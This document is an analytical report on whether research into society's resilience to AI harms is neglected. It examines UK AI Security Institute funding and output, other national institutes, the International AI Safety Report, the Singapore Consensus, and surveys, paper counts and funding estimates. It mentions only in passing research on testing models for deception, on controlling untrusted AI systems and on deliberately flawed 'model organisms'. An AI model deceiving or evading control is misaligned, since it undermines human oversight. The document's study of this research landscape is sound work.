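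| Scheme | Opened | Money | Size of grant | Applications | Projects chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October 2024 | Up to £4 million awarded, from £8.5 million announced | Up to £200,000 | Over 300 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million announced | £50,000 to £200,000 | – | – |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million in total funding | £50,000 to £1 million | Over 800 | 60 |

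The Alignment Project had almost seven times as much money as the same institute's systemic grants programme awarded. Its average grant, about £450,000, was more than twice the maximum systemic grant. A reader might take this difference alone as a sign of neglect.

Part of the funding gap between the Alignment Project and the systemic grants may reflect what AI companies and philanthropists wanted to support. Much of the alignment money came from outside the British government, although the published total does not show how much British taxpayers contributed. The institute named no companies or foundations as funders of the systemic grants. About 7.5 per cent of applicants to the Alignment Project succeeded, against just under 7 per cent for the systemic grants, so if a low success rate shows that a field is short of money, alignment was short of money too.

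Alignment research also lost a promised funding round. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said that applications for the next Alignment Project round would open that summer. By August, the institute was saying on its website *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant schemes. The lack of a second phase of systemic grants therefore does not by itself show that the institute had turned away from resilience.

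### Resilience in the institute's own research

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025, sets out priorities for the institute's own researchers and lists societal resilience as one of six risk domains. The others are cyber misuse, dual-use science (chiefly biology and chemistry that could serve good or harmful ends), criminal misuse, autonomous systems and human influence. The agenda calls the resilience work "a new research activity for 2025". It omits the details of dual-use science because the work is sensitive. Of the five domains it does describe, resilience is the only one with no example of completed or current work.

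The institute chose its domains based on how severe the harm is, how much the domain bears on national security, how much the most advanced AI adds to the danger, and whether a government body is best placed to help. None of these criteria measures how much work others are already doing. In its summary, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), the trade association techUK described the institute's work as focused on research that academia and industry cannot do or are not doing. That would be a claim of neglect, but techUK offered no comparison to support it.

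The agenda mainly proposes measuring resilience before trying to improve it. The institute said it was unclear how critical sectors were using advanced AI, how quickly adoption would spread, and how well British society would cope. Its researchers planned to collect data on AI use, conduct interviews and field observations, and model risks such as unstable markets, overreliance on AI and job losses. They would then work with outside experts to identify effective mitigations.

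This order of work is sensible, but it means the heading covers a somewhat different subject from societal resilience as defined at the start. If a hospital relies on a diagnostic model that fails, the problem belongs in the resilience domain, whereas a criminal attack on the hospital's records using a model falls mostly under cyber misuse. In the cyber section, the institute plans to study how organisations can harden their systems and whether earlier access to AI would help defenders. Counting only the projects under the resilience heading would miss this work and include studies of AI adoption that may never lead to a protective measure.

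The institute introduced its Societal Resilience Team on 24 July 2025. In the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team chose four problems to begin with:

1. Overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as running an energy grid.
2. Emotional dependence on AI companions, especially among young people.
3. Fraud and other crime.
4. Instability in financial markets as AI agents make connected decisions.

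The team planned to map how people use AI, find out who is vulnerable, build monitoring systems and test possible solutions. It justified the work by citing a shortage of reliable data and the government's ability to develop mitigations "that may not otherwise happen". These are reasons to expect a gap, but the team did not describe the mitigations that companies, charities and regulators were already developing.

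By late 2026 the team's visible output was mostly measurement. According to the AI Security Institute, two posts carried the Societal Resilience label in July 2025: an introduction to the team and an article on tracking how criminals might use AI. On 26 March 2026 the institute published a larger piece of work under the same label, with a method for monitoring the tasks that AI agents perform and an analysis of 177,000 tools that agents can use. This contributes directly to mapping, the team's first step. It can show where agents are spreading, which helps in deciding what to protect, but counting tools does not show whether a bank or a power company could cope if an agent failed.

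Other parts of the AI Security Institute did related work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, included a chapter on societal impacts. In early 2026, staff published a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity and a framework for measuring how far models can assist fraud and cybercrime. They also shared work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI. In May, the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft to research societal resilience and test model capabilities and safeguards.

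None of these titles and summaries mentions a trial of a resilience measure. The team promised to stress-test mitigations and may be doing so without having published yet. So far, it has published more about how AI is spreading than about which protections work.

Resilience nonetheless remained part of the AI Security Institute's programme. A 2026 list of the institute's research questions includes how to make society more resilient as critical sectors adopt AI. This question comes last, after questions about what models can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold.

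### Institutes in other countries

No other government institute had a close equivalent to the UK programme. Most were founded to test AI systems or set standards for them, and their joint work had the same focus.

The nearest shared effort concerned synthetic content, which is AI-generated text, images, audio and video. At the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024, governments and philanthropic funders pledged more than $11 million for research on its risks, though some of the pledges were for broader programmes. Some of this research, such as work on records of where a video came from, overlaps with resilience, while other parts, such as safeguards that stop a model from generating abusive images, are prevention. The American contribution was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the US government dismantled the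 following year.

The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its main work more accurately. The recent work reported by the AI Security Institute is largely about agreeing how to evaluate AI. In July 2025 members tested how AI agents handle sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, and in July 2026 they met in Seoul to discuss good practice in evaluation.

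In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned the country's AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's tasks include developing guidelines for secure AI systems, making voluntary agreements with developers, and testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but they do not include societal resilience. Its joint assessment with the UK institute of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is typical of its work.

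The Japanese institute's 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety covers properties of an AI system such as toxic output, fairness, security and robustness, but has no heading for societal resilience. Korea's institute opened in November 2024 with divisions for policy, evaluation and safety research, and none specifically for resilience. Both institutes' work can still help society cope, for instance when hospitals learn from an evaluation that a product is unreliable, but neither set up a separate resilience programme like Britain's.

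Canada is harder to classify. Its institute, which opened in the same month with C$50 million over five years, supports research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. One project aims to help courts deal with AI-generated evidence and would fit in the British systemic programme. The institute was also among the Alignment Project's first group of funders, so it has funded both kinds of work, but it has no main programme named after resilience.

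Singapore's institute gives the term the most prominence, though in a document that belongs to a wider group. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) is its online copy of the July 2026 consensus statement, which includes a chapter on resilience. Hosting the statement signals support but does not commit the institute's staff or budget to the research in that chapter.

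The European Union's vocabulary is misleading because the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, uses "systemic risk" for large-scale risks that arise from the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that provide those models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, under the supervision of the European AI Office. The 2025 code of practice for these companies concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It has no separate programme to improve the resilience of hospitals, banks and other institutions that use AI.

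European law does address that problem elsewhere. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to prepare for disruptions to their computer systems, test those preparations and report major incidents. These rules apply whether or not AI caused the disruption. Because financial supervisors enforce the rules, a count of resilience work at AI institutes would leave them out.

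## The first International AI Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus

In November 2023, the countries at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support an international review of the science of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. In April 2025, researchers meeting in Singapore used the report's first full edition as a basis for a list of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. That edition of the report had no section on societal resilience, and the Singapore Consensus had one paragraph on it.

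### The mandate and method of the review

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the review, and the UK's AI Safety Institute hosted its secretariat. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel, which helped set the scope and commented on the draft. The writers had full discretion over the content. Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues published an interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The same three led the full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which had 96 contributors, up from 75 for the interim edition, and came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris.

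Both editions covered what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and which technical methods can reduce them. The January edition made no policy recommendations. These limits excluded much of what makes a society resilient. For example, a hospital's offline backups are not a technique for managing an AI system, and a rule requiring hospitals to keep them is a policy. Defensive uses of AI fell within the mandate, because the report included ways of using general-purpose AI itself to reduce risks.

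The rules on evidence may also have mattered. The January edition considered work published before 5 December 2024 and looked for signs of quality such as original findings, a clear account of methods and limitations, and influence in the scientific community. These rules are sensible for a review, but a new field has few influential papers. The paper on adaptation by Bernardi and colleagues, for example, was less than a year old. A review may contain little on a subject because few people have studied it, or because the relevant work belongs to another discipline, such as emergency planning.

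### Resilience, adaptation and defence in the first editions

Neither edition has a heading for societal resilience in its table of contents. The interim edition's chapter on reducing risks covers safety engineering, training, monitoring, fairness and privacy, and the January edition's equivalent is similar. In their key findings, the January writers also listed questions on which researchers broadly agree that progress would help:

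- how fast capabilities will advance
- which risk thresholds should trigger action
- how policymakers can get the information they need
- how to assess risks reliably
- how models work internally
- how to design them to behave reliably

The list does not include how well society could withstand an attack or a failure.

The words "resilience", "adaptation" and "defensive" appear in the January edition's sections on particular risks. The section on manipulating public opinion uses "resilience" in a narrow sense. Studies had found that fake news mostly reached specific groups of users, but according to the report, this did not show that people were highly resilient to manipulation. The report also describes a study in which people who worked together became better at detecting AI-written text, by about 6 per cent for non-experts and 13 per cent for experts. Nobody knew whether such efforts would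 make the public more resilient in the long term. The word also appears in the name of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank whose comments both editions acknowledge.

The same section raises the possibility that people will adapt to AI-generated content by changing how they judge sources, as they did when image-editing software appeared. The hope is that people will do this without help, whereas Bernardi and colleagues used "adaptation" mainly for deliberate measures.

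The International AI Safety Report discussed defence most fully in its section on cyberattacks. According to the report, AI would favour attackers only if it automated their tasks but not the matching defences, or if attackers could use the best systems and some defenders could not. Hospitals, one of the report's examples, may be slow to adopt AI-based defences because many have little money for security and a mixture of old computer networks. Electricity substations may be slow too, because operators have to meet strict requirements before they install anything new. Attackers have no such constraints. Installing a patch also takes time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, continued to expose systems for weeks after the patch came out.

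Defenders also had some successes. Google used an AI tool called Big Sleep to find an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, which was then fixed. In biology, one study found that some DNA-screening software missed a large proportion of the dangerous sequences that AI tools had redesigned to look unfamiliar, but that updated software could detect about 97 per cent of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses DNA screening as one of its main examples of a resilience measure, whereas the January 2025 report covered it in the discussion of biological and chemical weapons.

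The January International AI Safety Report therefore describes several weaknesses in society's defences without bringing them together. Its cyber section ends by referring readers to the sections on assessing risks, training more trustworthy models, monitoring and privacy. All four belong to a chapter on managing AI systems, so a reader worried about slow patching in hospitals has no obvious place to look next. The main evidence gaps named in the cyber section are how well AI performs in realistic attacks and how much it could help human attackers, not how well defences work.

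The best argument for resilience in the January edition is in its discussion of an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early against a risk, the effort may be unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late. Cheating with AI in education, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. The International AI Safety Report concluded that preparation is more valuable when a risk can emerge quickly. Resilience measures fit this reasoning well, since a hospital's backups are useful even if an AI attack never comes. However, the report's own examples of preparation were early warning systems and frameworks that require AI developers to take precautions or provide evidence of safety.

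### How the Singapore Consensus was written

A committee of eight researchers, including Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT, drafted the Singapore document. They drew on the January report and 13 other research agendas, and sent the draft to the more than 100 people from 11 countries attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. Attendees included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety institutes, all speaking for themselves rather than their employers. After several rounds of comments, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out on 8 May. The organisers called it a "living document" and invited further views.

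Several people worked on both the Singapore document and the January report. Bengio, who had chaired the report, sat on the Singapore drafting committee with Russell, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang, three of the report's senior advisers. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing in Singapore, Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper, had also worked on the report. So if both documents pay little attention to resilience, that is weaker evidence of a general view than the same result from two separate groups would be.

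### A paragraph on the last page

The section on societal resilience research has five sentences and 117 words, excluding citations, which is roughly 1 per cent of the main text. It is on the last page before the references, and its summary at the start of the chapter is more than half as long as the section.

The paragraph begins with the idea that harm from AI may spread through society as a cascade instead of arriving as separate events. Resilience may therefore have to cover many kinds of threat, a point for which the contributors cite Bernardi and colleagues. They then recommend research in three areas:

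1. Strengthening economic, biological and information security infrastructure against disruption and misuse involving AI.
2. Working out how institutions and norms can adapt as AI systems come to act as autonomous entities, and perhaps gain recognition as such.
3. Coordinating the people who must detect, respond to and recover from accidents or misuse.

The first and third areas fit the hospital example closely. The second covers different questions, such as whether a court should hold a company to a contract its AI agent signed. A country could answer that question well and still have hospitals that cannot recover their records after an attack.

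For many other topics, the contributors explained what current methods can't do and where research should go next. For example, they noted that people can remove watermarks from AI-generated content, and called for developing more reliable ways to identify it and building them into AI products. The resilience paragraph has no such detail. A funder could learn from it which broad areas to support, but not who already worked in them, which problem to start with, or how to tell whether a project had succeeded.

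Elsewhere in the document, the contributors asked how to isolate compromised parts of a system while keeping critical functions running. They also suggested that companies and countries share reports of serious AI incidents, as competing aircraft manufacturers do with accidents. The 1 per cent figure therefore understates the document's coverage of resilience, although most of this other material is about monitoring AI systems and intervening when they fail.

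The rest of the document contains no claim that resilience was neglected either. In their introduction the contributors called for "accelerated investment in research" to keep pace with commercial progress in AI, but this referred to safety research in general. They were willing to point out shortages in other areas:

- They described research on "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to test safety methods, as "still underrepresented", and cited a survey in support.
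- They noted that there had been little empirical research on how well people can control AI systems built from separate modules, which is a form of evidence neglect.
- They observed that methods such as scenario planning and probabilistic risk assessment, familiar from other industries, were not yet widely used for AI risks, which is a form of implementation neglect.

The contributors could have made a similar claim about resilience if they had agreed on one. They may have thought the field already received enough attention, or they may not have discussed the question, and the text doesn't support one explanation over the other.

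### Why the paragraph was so short

Scope partly explains this. The 2025 Singapore Consensus covered only technical research that makes AI more trustworthy, excluding policy research, and acknowledged that technical solutions would not be enough. But excluding policy research can't be the whole explanation, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also excluded it and still made resilience one of its main areas.

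The structure probably mattered more. The 2025 document divides research into assessing the risks of AI systems, developing trustworthy ones, and controlling them after release. These parts correspond to the January report's sections on risk assessment, training and monitoring. That report had no section on resilience. The 2025 document placed resilience under "control", which the contributors defined as managing how a system behaves, often through a feedback loop, although resilience measures such as a hospital's backups do not manage an AI system's behaviour. The document also follows the life of an AI system, so a topic about the surrounding society naturally came last. The contributors did not rank their topics, so this position is not evidence that they thought resilience least important.

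The 13 agendas the committee used also tended to focus on models. They included a survey of alignment research, Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence, and US government guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. At least two of the 13 covered parts of resilience. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" included cyberdefence, and the UK institute's Challenge Fund was open to work on disruption to healthcare, finance and energy. But the resilience paragraph cites none of the 13. It cites separate work, including the paper by Bernardi and colleagues and a research roadmap on "polycrisis", meaning several crises that make each other worse. This suggests that the committee or the participants took the topic from outside the main agendas they were combining.

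### The argument of "AI as Normal Technology"

The same spring, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made resilience central to their advice on catastrophic risk. Both had contributed to the January report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer, but neither took part in the Singapore process. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to earlier general technologies. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), which recommended the essay in April, gave the example of electricity, which changed almost everything without people having to treat it as a separate species with its own aims.

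The policy advice depends on how quickly AI changes society. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expected AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades and told policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion". If diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, is slow, hospitals and regulators have time to notice new kinds of failure and adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommended that governments make reducing uncertainty about AI a high priority.

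They opposed drastic interventions that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control, arguing that such measures will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. If a government licensed only three companies to offer advanced AI, for example, hospitals would depend on those three, and a flaw in one company's system could disrupt many hospitals at once. The January report had warned of such simultaneous failures where a few AI systems serve whole sectors. Restricting access can therefore weaken resilience as well as compete with it for money.

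Kapoor had used part of this reasoning in a 2024 paper, which Bernardi and colleagues quote. He and his co-authors argued that anyone assessing how people might misuse an AI model should also consider society's existing defences and whether it could add new ones. Bernardi and colleagues considered this idea of defence much the same as their own idea of adaptation, though Kapoor's paper covered only misuse. They saw adaptation as a complement to limits on access, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor made resilience the overarching approach.

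### Objections and replies

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, rejected the premise that AI is a normal technology. The post accepted that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denied that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A technology could spread slowly and still change human life more than any before it. However, the blogger thought the policy conclusions might be correct for the opposite reason. If AI is exceptionally powerful, it is too dangerous for a country to slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. The case for building defences can therefore hold even if AI isn't "normal", but the case for leaving access open is less secure because it depends more on AI not being exceptionally dangerous.

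A related difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor set out to describe the median outcome and did not try to estimate probabilities. Policy on catastrophes often depends on outcomes far from the median. Let *p* be the probability that AI is normal, *A* the damage that drastic restrictions would do in that case, and *B* the damage they would prevent if AI is not normal. Restrictions are worthwhile on average if

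(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *A*.

If *p* is 90 per cent, *B* has to be more than nine times *A*. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everyone will easily accept that ratio, and may favour restrictions while agreeing that AI is probably normal. Someone who doubts that restrictions would work will put *B* close to zero. The essay's emphasis on reducing uncertainty partly addresses this disagreement, since better evidence about *p* would help both. Resilience is also useful whether AI is normal or not, though in the second case it may not be enough.

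Slow diffusion of AI can create risks as well as reduce them. The January report's evidence on cyberattacks suggests that hospitals and power companies adopt new technology slowly, while attackers can use it at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism is therefore most convincing for harms that arise when institutions deploy AI themselves, such as a hospital relying on a faulty diagnostic model, and less convincing for attacks from outside. A defender of the essay could answer that this is why policymakers should promote diffusion, so that the hospital gets tools for finding and repairing flaws sooner, but slow installation would still limit the benefit.

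According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work, the essay's argument does not extend to laws on the harms of present and near-future AI, such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. A government could follow Narayanan and Kapoor on catastrophic risk and still regulate these harms.

Someone can argue strongly for resilience without claiming that it is neglected. Narayanan thought resilience was the right strategy, but when he asked in his slides how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks, he answered that "we have work to do but we're on track".

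## What expert surveys and counts of papers, people and money show

Neither of the two 2025 documents measured how much work on resilience was already under way. Between 2024 and 2026, others tried to measure AI safety research by surveying experts, counting papers and staff, or adding up grants. Most of them defined the field in a way that largely excluded resilience, so a low figure for resilience in their data is weak evidence that few people work on it.

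### How experts ranked research areas

O'Brien and colleagues ran their survey from December 2024 to March 2025 and received 546 assessments of 105 research areas, about five per area. The 53 respondents assessed areas only in the categories they knew. Among the 43 who described their background, 84 per cent named machine learning or computer science as their main field and only 7 per cent named public policy or governance.

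The top-ranked areas were ways to anticipate and test what AI models can do. Predicting which new abilities appear as models grow came first, followed by tests of whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and then tests for deception and persuasion. The exact order means little with so few ratings. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it five out of five. If one had given it four, it would have dropped to third place. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as "directional".

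No area on the list had resilience in its name. The closest was research on how networks of AI agents could destabilise the systems they operate in, such as financial markets and energy grids. It ranked 18th of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank, averaging 4.33 for importance and 3.83 for tractability on a scale where four means "agree". If one of its six raters had scored its importance one point higher, it would have ranked 15th. Monitoring, threat detection and incident response ranked 33rd, but that area's description was about intruders who attack the computers that run AI models, not about teams that help organisations such as hospitals through an attack.

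Methods for identifying AI-written content, which could help people resist misinformation, got too few ratings to rank, as did every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the many machine learning academics in the sample may have skewed the responses towards topics popular in their field.

The survey's lack of a question about neglect matters less for choosing grants than for describing the field. Respondents judged what an additional $10 million would achieve, which is close to *p*′(*R*), the progress from one more dollar, in the 80,000 Hours formula. That quantity already includes neglect, because a respondent who knows that a field has plenty of money should expect less from another $10 million. A funder who multiplied the survey's "promise" scores by a separate score for neglect would count neglect twice. But nobody can infer a field's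 size from its score, because another $10 million may achieve a lot either when few people have started or when a large, well-funded group has just found a method that works.

The free-text answers contain a little direct evidence of a funding shortage. Of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for top researchers. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that this work still gets too little money for its importance. Five responses out of 31 are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the work mostly involves testing and monitoring models rather than making society more resilient.

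The size of the hypothetical grant also shaped the ranking. Controlling access to the files that make up an AI model scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and several other kinds of security engineering showed a similar gap. O'Brien and colleagues think such work needs larger programmes over more years. Much resilience work would probably show the same gap in a survey like this. A $10 million grant might pay for a good study of how hospitals recover from attacks, but it would do little to replace their old computer networks.

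*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by the security company Irregular, ranks work on AI security by importance and cost-effectiveness. Irregular finds that shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices are the most cost-effective priorities, and says the field lacks common tools of this kind. That is a claim of neglect, though it comes from a company that works on these problems with AI developers, other businesses and governments. The priorities Irregular considers most important tend to need deep technical research or action by governments or large institutions, and many are among the hardest to carry out.

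### How counts of papers treat resilience

Counting papers relies less on opinion than a survey does, but someone still has to decide which papers qualify. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed the papers on "safe AI development" that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They defined the term as building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They found 80 papers and sorted them into 11 categories. Better use of human feedback in training accounted for 39 per cent of the papers, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, for 24 per cent. They found no papers in two categories, safety when several AI systems interact and ways to control an untrusted AI system.

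None of the 11 categories was resilience. Delaney and colleagues listed systemic AI safety, such as AI-assisted cyberdefence, as another kind of research that might be valuable, but put it outside the scope of their study. The total of 80 papers therefore excludes any work the three companies published on, for example, protecting hospitals from cyberattacks.

Because companies keep some of their research private, Delaney and colleagues also asked whether reputation, regulatory pressure or the prospect of more useful products gave companies a reason to do each kind of work. They found few or no papers on safety with several interacting AI systems, designing AI to be safe from the start, or deliberately flawed "model organisms", and they didn't expect companies' incentives to work on these three areas to grow much stronger. This is a better argument for outside funding than a low count alone,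 since it gives a reason to expect the gap to last.

The same analysis would probably give different answers for different parts of resilience. An AI company can sell a tool that finds and repairs software flaws, so it has a reason to do that research without outside funding. It would earn little from studying how a hospital can keep working during an outage by using paper records. Outside funders who want to avoid duplicating what companies already do may therefore do better to support work like the hospital study, even if both kinds of research have equally few papers today.

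Other mappings of the companies' work have different limits. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) concentrates on AI in use, a stage that Delaney and colleagues left out. It argues that outside researchers will probably need protection from legal liability before they can get purpose-built access to data on deployed systems. Otherwise, they would depend on partnerships with companies. Such data would help resilience work by showing where AI fails, but it concerns the AI system more than the organizations, such as hospitals, that rely on it. *Safety blogs* covers 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by DeepMind, but sorts them only into safety, capabilities and other, so a paper on resilience could end up in any of the three.

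*Still a drop in the bucket*, a much broader count by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimates that researchers published about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Annual output more than quadrupled over that period but was still only about 2 per cent of all AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too. An earlier edition found the same percentage, and Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that there seemed to be "more talk about safety than hard data".

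The 2 per cent figure is safety's share of all AI research, including applied work. By ETO's later figures, about a tenth of AI research concerns medicine. A surge of papers on reading X-rays would lower safety's share even if no researchers left safety. The percentage therefore does not show whether safety has too few researchers, and it shows even less about resilience, which ETO's definition of safety mostly excludes.

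According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, a paper counts if it focuses on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects. Research that uses AI against problems that exist independently of it, such as research on detecting cyber intrusions, normally doesn't count. Indirect effects on society, such as AI gradually destabilising some types of government, don't count either. Policy research is less likely to qualify. Training for the people who use an AI system does qualify, so the definition includes some preparation for AI failures but excludes most defences against attack.

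ETO labelled a sample of articles by hand, then used that sample and a set of keyword rules to train a program that classified the rest. ETO calls the totals estimates because the program sometimes includes papers that don't belong and the data cover only articles with English titles and abstracts. The omission of resilience follows from the definition, so a better program would not fix it.

The same database holds research on defence under other headings. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) introduced separate pages on AI in cybersecurity and in cyberdefence. The announcement gives no totals for these topics, but they could be large. ETO counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024 and says they are about 10 per cent of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. If 1 per cent of those were about cyberdefence, there would be about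 20,000 of them, almost half as many as ETO's earlier count for all of AI safety.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* is the most recent large count and covers the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to 2026, based on titles and abstracts. The model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

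The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects, none of which was resilience. Interpretability had 657 papers, policy and governance had 26, and biological risk had three. Even if all 29 papers in the last two subjects dealt with resilience, they would make up only 1.2 per cent of the safety papers.

The 1.2 per cent figure may understate the amount of resilience research. The model first had to separate safety papers from papers on general capabilities, and it may well have put a paper on an AI tool for repairing software in the second group. The choice of conferences also leaves out most specialists in computer security, public health and emergency planning, as with the 2021 ratings by Hendrycks and colleagues. The analysts acknowledge that much AI safety research also appears as preprints, reports and blog posts, which they did not count.

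Topics can also drop out of a count because they succeed. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. By one rough measure, papers on the technique rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it stopped being a safety topic and became standard practice. Many resilience measures were already standard practice before AI safety existed as a field. Offline backups, for example, are so ordinary that hardly anyone would write about them as AI safety research.

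Three imaginary papers show how the definitions work in practice. The entries are a reading of each count's published rules, and some are guesses.

| Imaginary paper | Delaney and colleagues | ETO | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tool that spots intruders in hospital networks | Out of scope | Not AI safety | Probably general capabilities |
| A study of how fast hospitals recover from AI-assisted attacks | Out of scope | Probably not AI safety | Unlikely to appear at these conferences |
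| A course that teaches nurses to catch a diagnostic model's errors | Out of scope | AI safety | Unlikely to appear at these conferences |

Only one of the nine entries would count toward an AI safety total, and ETO would not label that paper as resilience.

### Staff

Headcounts also don't separate out work on resilience. According to a rough public tally from September 2025, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical work and 500 worked on governance, advocacy and related subjects. The tally sorts whole organisations into categories such as interpretability, evaluations and governance, but has no category for resilience. It lists the UK AI Security Institute under evaluations and governance, so the institute's Societal Resilience Team is not counted separately.

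The numbers could also be too high or too low. Some university centres on the list cover AI ethics in general, and only part of their staff work on the risks of advanced AI. Many academics who do work on those risks aren't counted because they belong to no AI safety organisation. The conference data suggest that this uncounted group is large. In 2026 the analysts retrieved the full text of 954 safety papers and found links to the safety organisations or funders they were tracking in only 150, although they think they missed about a tenth of the links to organisations. If most AI safety papers come from outside the dedicated organisations, the same may be true of resilience work, since the people who do it often work for hospitals, power companies or public health agencies.

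### Estimates of funding

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a public digest from 2026, lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety with best guesses of how much each gives. The guesses total about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

The compiler used several methods to get these figures. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is the sum of its published grants, and the compiler did not know how much more it had given privately. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, the compiler estimated the 2026 figure by doubling the increase in its reported total over the first half of the year. Other 2026 figures come from the funders' own plans. The apparent tripling in a year therefore compares money that had mostly been given with money that funders were expected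 to give. Some money also appears twice, because one funder on the list may give to another.

The bulletin leaves out governments and the AI companies' own research budgets, and it does not divide the money by research area. One funder on the list, the OpenAI Foundation, is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and has a programme called "AI resilience". The compiler expects the programme to give about $250 million in 2026, after nothing in 2025. If all of that went to resilience, resilience would receive about 14 per cent of the year's expected total. However, the programme also covers the safety of AI models, which is mostly prevention, and the effects of AI on young people, as well as biosecurity and cybersecurity. The bulletin gives no amounts for the separate parts.

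*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* breaks down the grants of one smaller funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn finances. An analyst went through the websites of the 89 organisations that the fund recommended for grants and assigned each one to one or two causes. Of about $34 million, 86 per cent went to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity. This method is reasonable when the funder has not divided the budget itself, but it classifies organisations, and a single organisation may work on both prevention and resilience.

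### Spending that no AI safety count includes

SFF's budget shows how much the result depends on where the boundary is drawn. The fund gave about $29 million in AI grants and about $2.4 million in biosecurity grants. The analysis doesn't say how much of the AI money went to resilience, but suppose, for illustration, that it was 2 per cent, or roughly $600,000. An analyst who looked only at AI grants would then report that the fund spent less than 2 per cent of its budget on resilience, and might well call resilience neglected.

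Another analyst could include the biosecurity grants, because detecting an outbreak early helps whether or not AI contributed to it. The total for resilience would then be about $3 million, or 9 per cent of the budget, which is five times the first figure. The two totals differ only because the analysts classify the same grants differently. The second is probably too high, since some biosecurity work tries to stop people from making a pathogen, which is prevention rather than resilience.

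Funders define AI resilience differently. The OpenAI Foundation includes biosecurity in it, whereas the analysis of SFF's grants treats biosecurity as a separate cause. If both funded the same laboratory to develop a test for new viruses, the OpenAI Foundation's grant would count towards AI resilience and SFF's would not. Totals that combine figures from several funders therefore mix definitions, and a year-on-year rise may partly reflect the arrival of a funder that uses a broad one.

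Public spending on resilience makes the problem much bigger, because the AI safety totals include none of it. Health agencies watch for outbreaks, emergency planners rehearse power cuts, and hospitals pay technicians to patch software and keep backups. Most of this work would help in an AI-assisted attack. If 55 regional health systems each spent $10 million a year on backups and emergency drills, their combined $550 million would match all the AI safety philanthropy that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* records for 2025.

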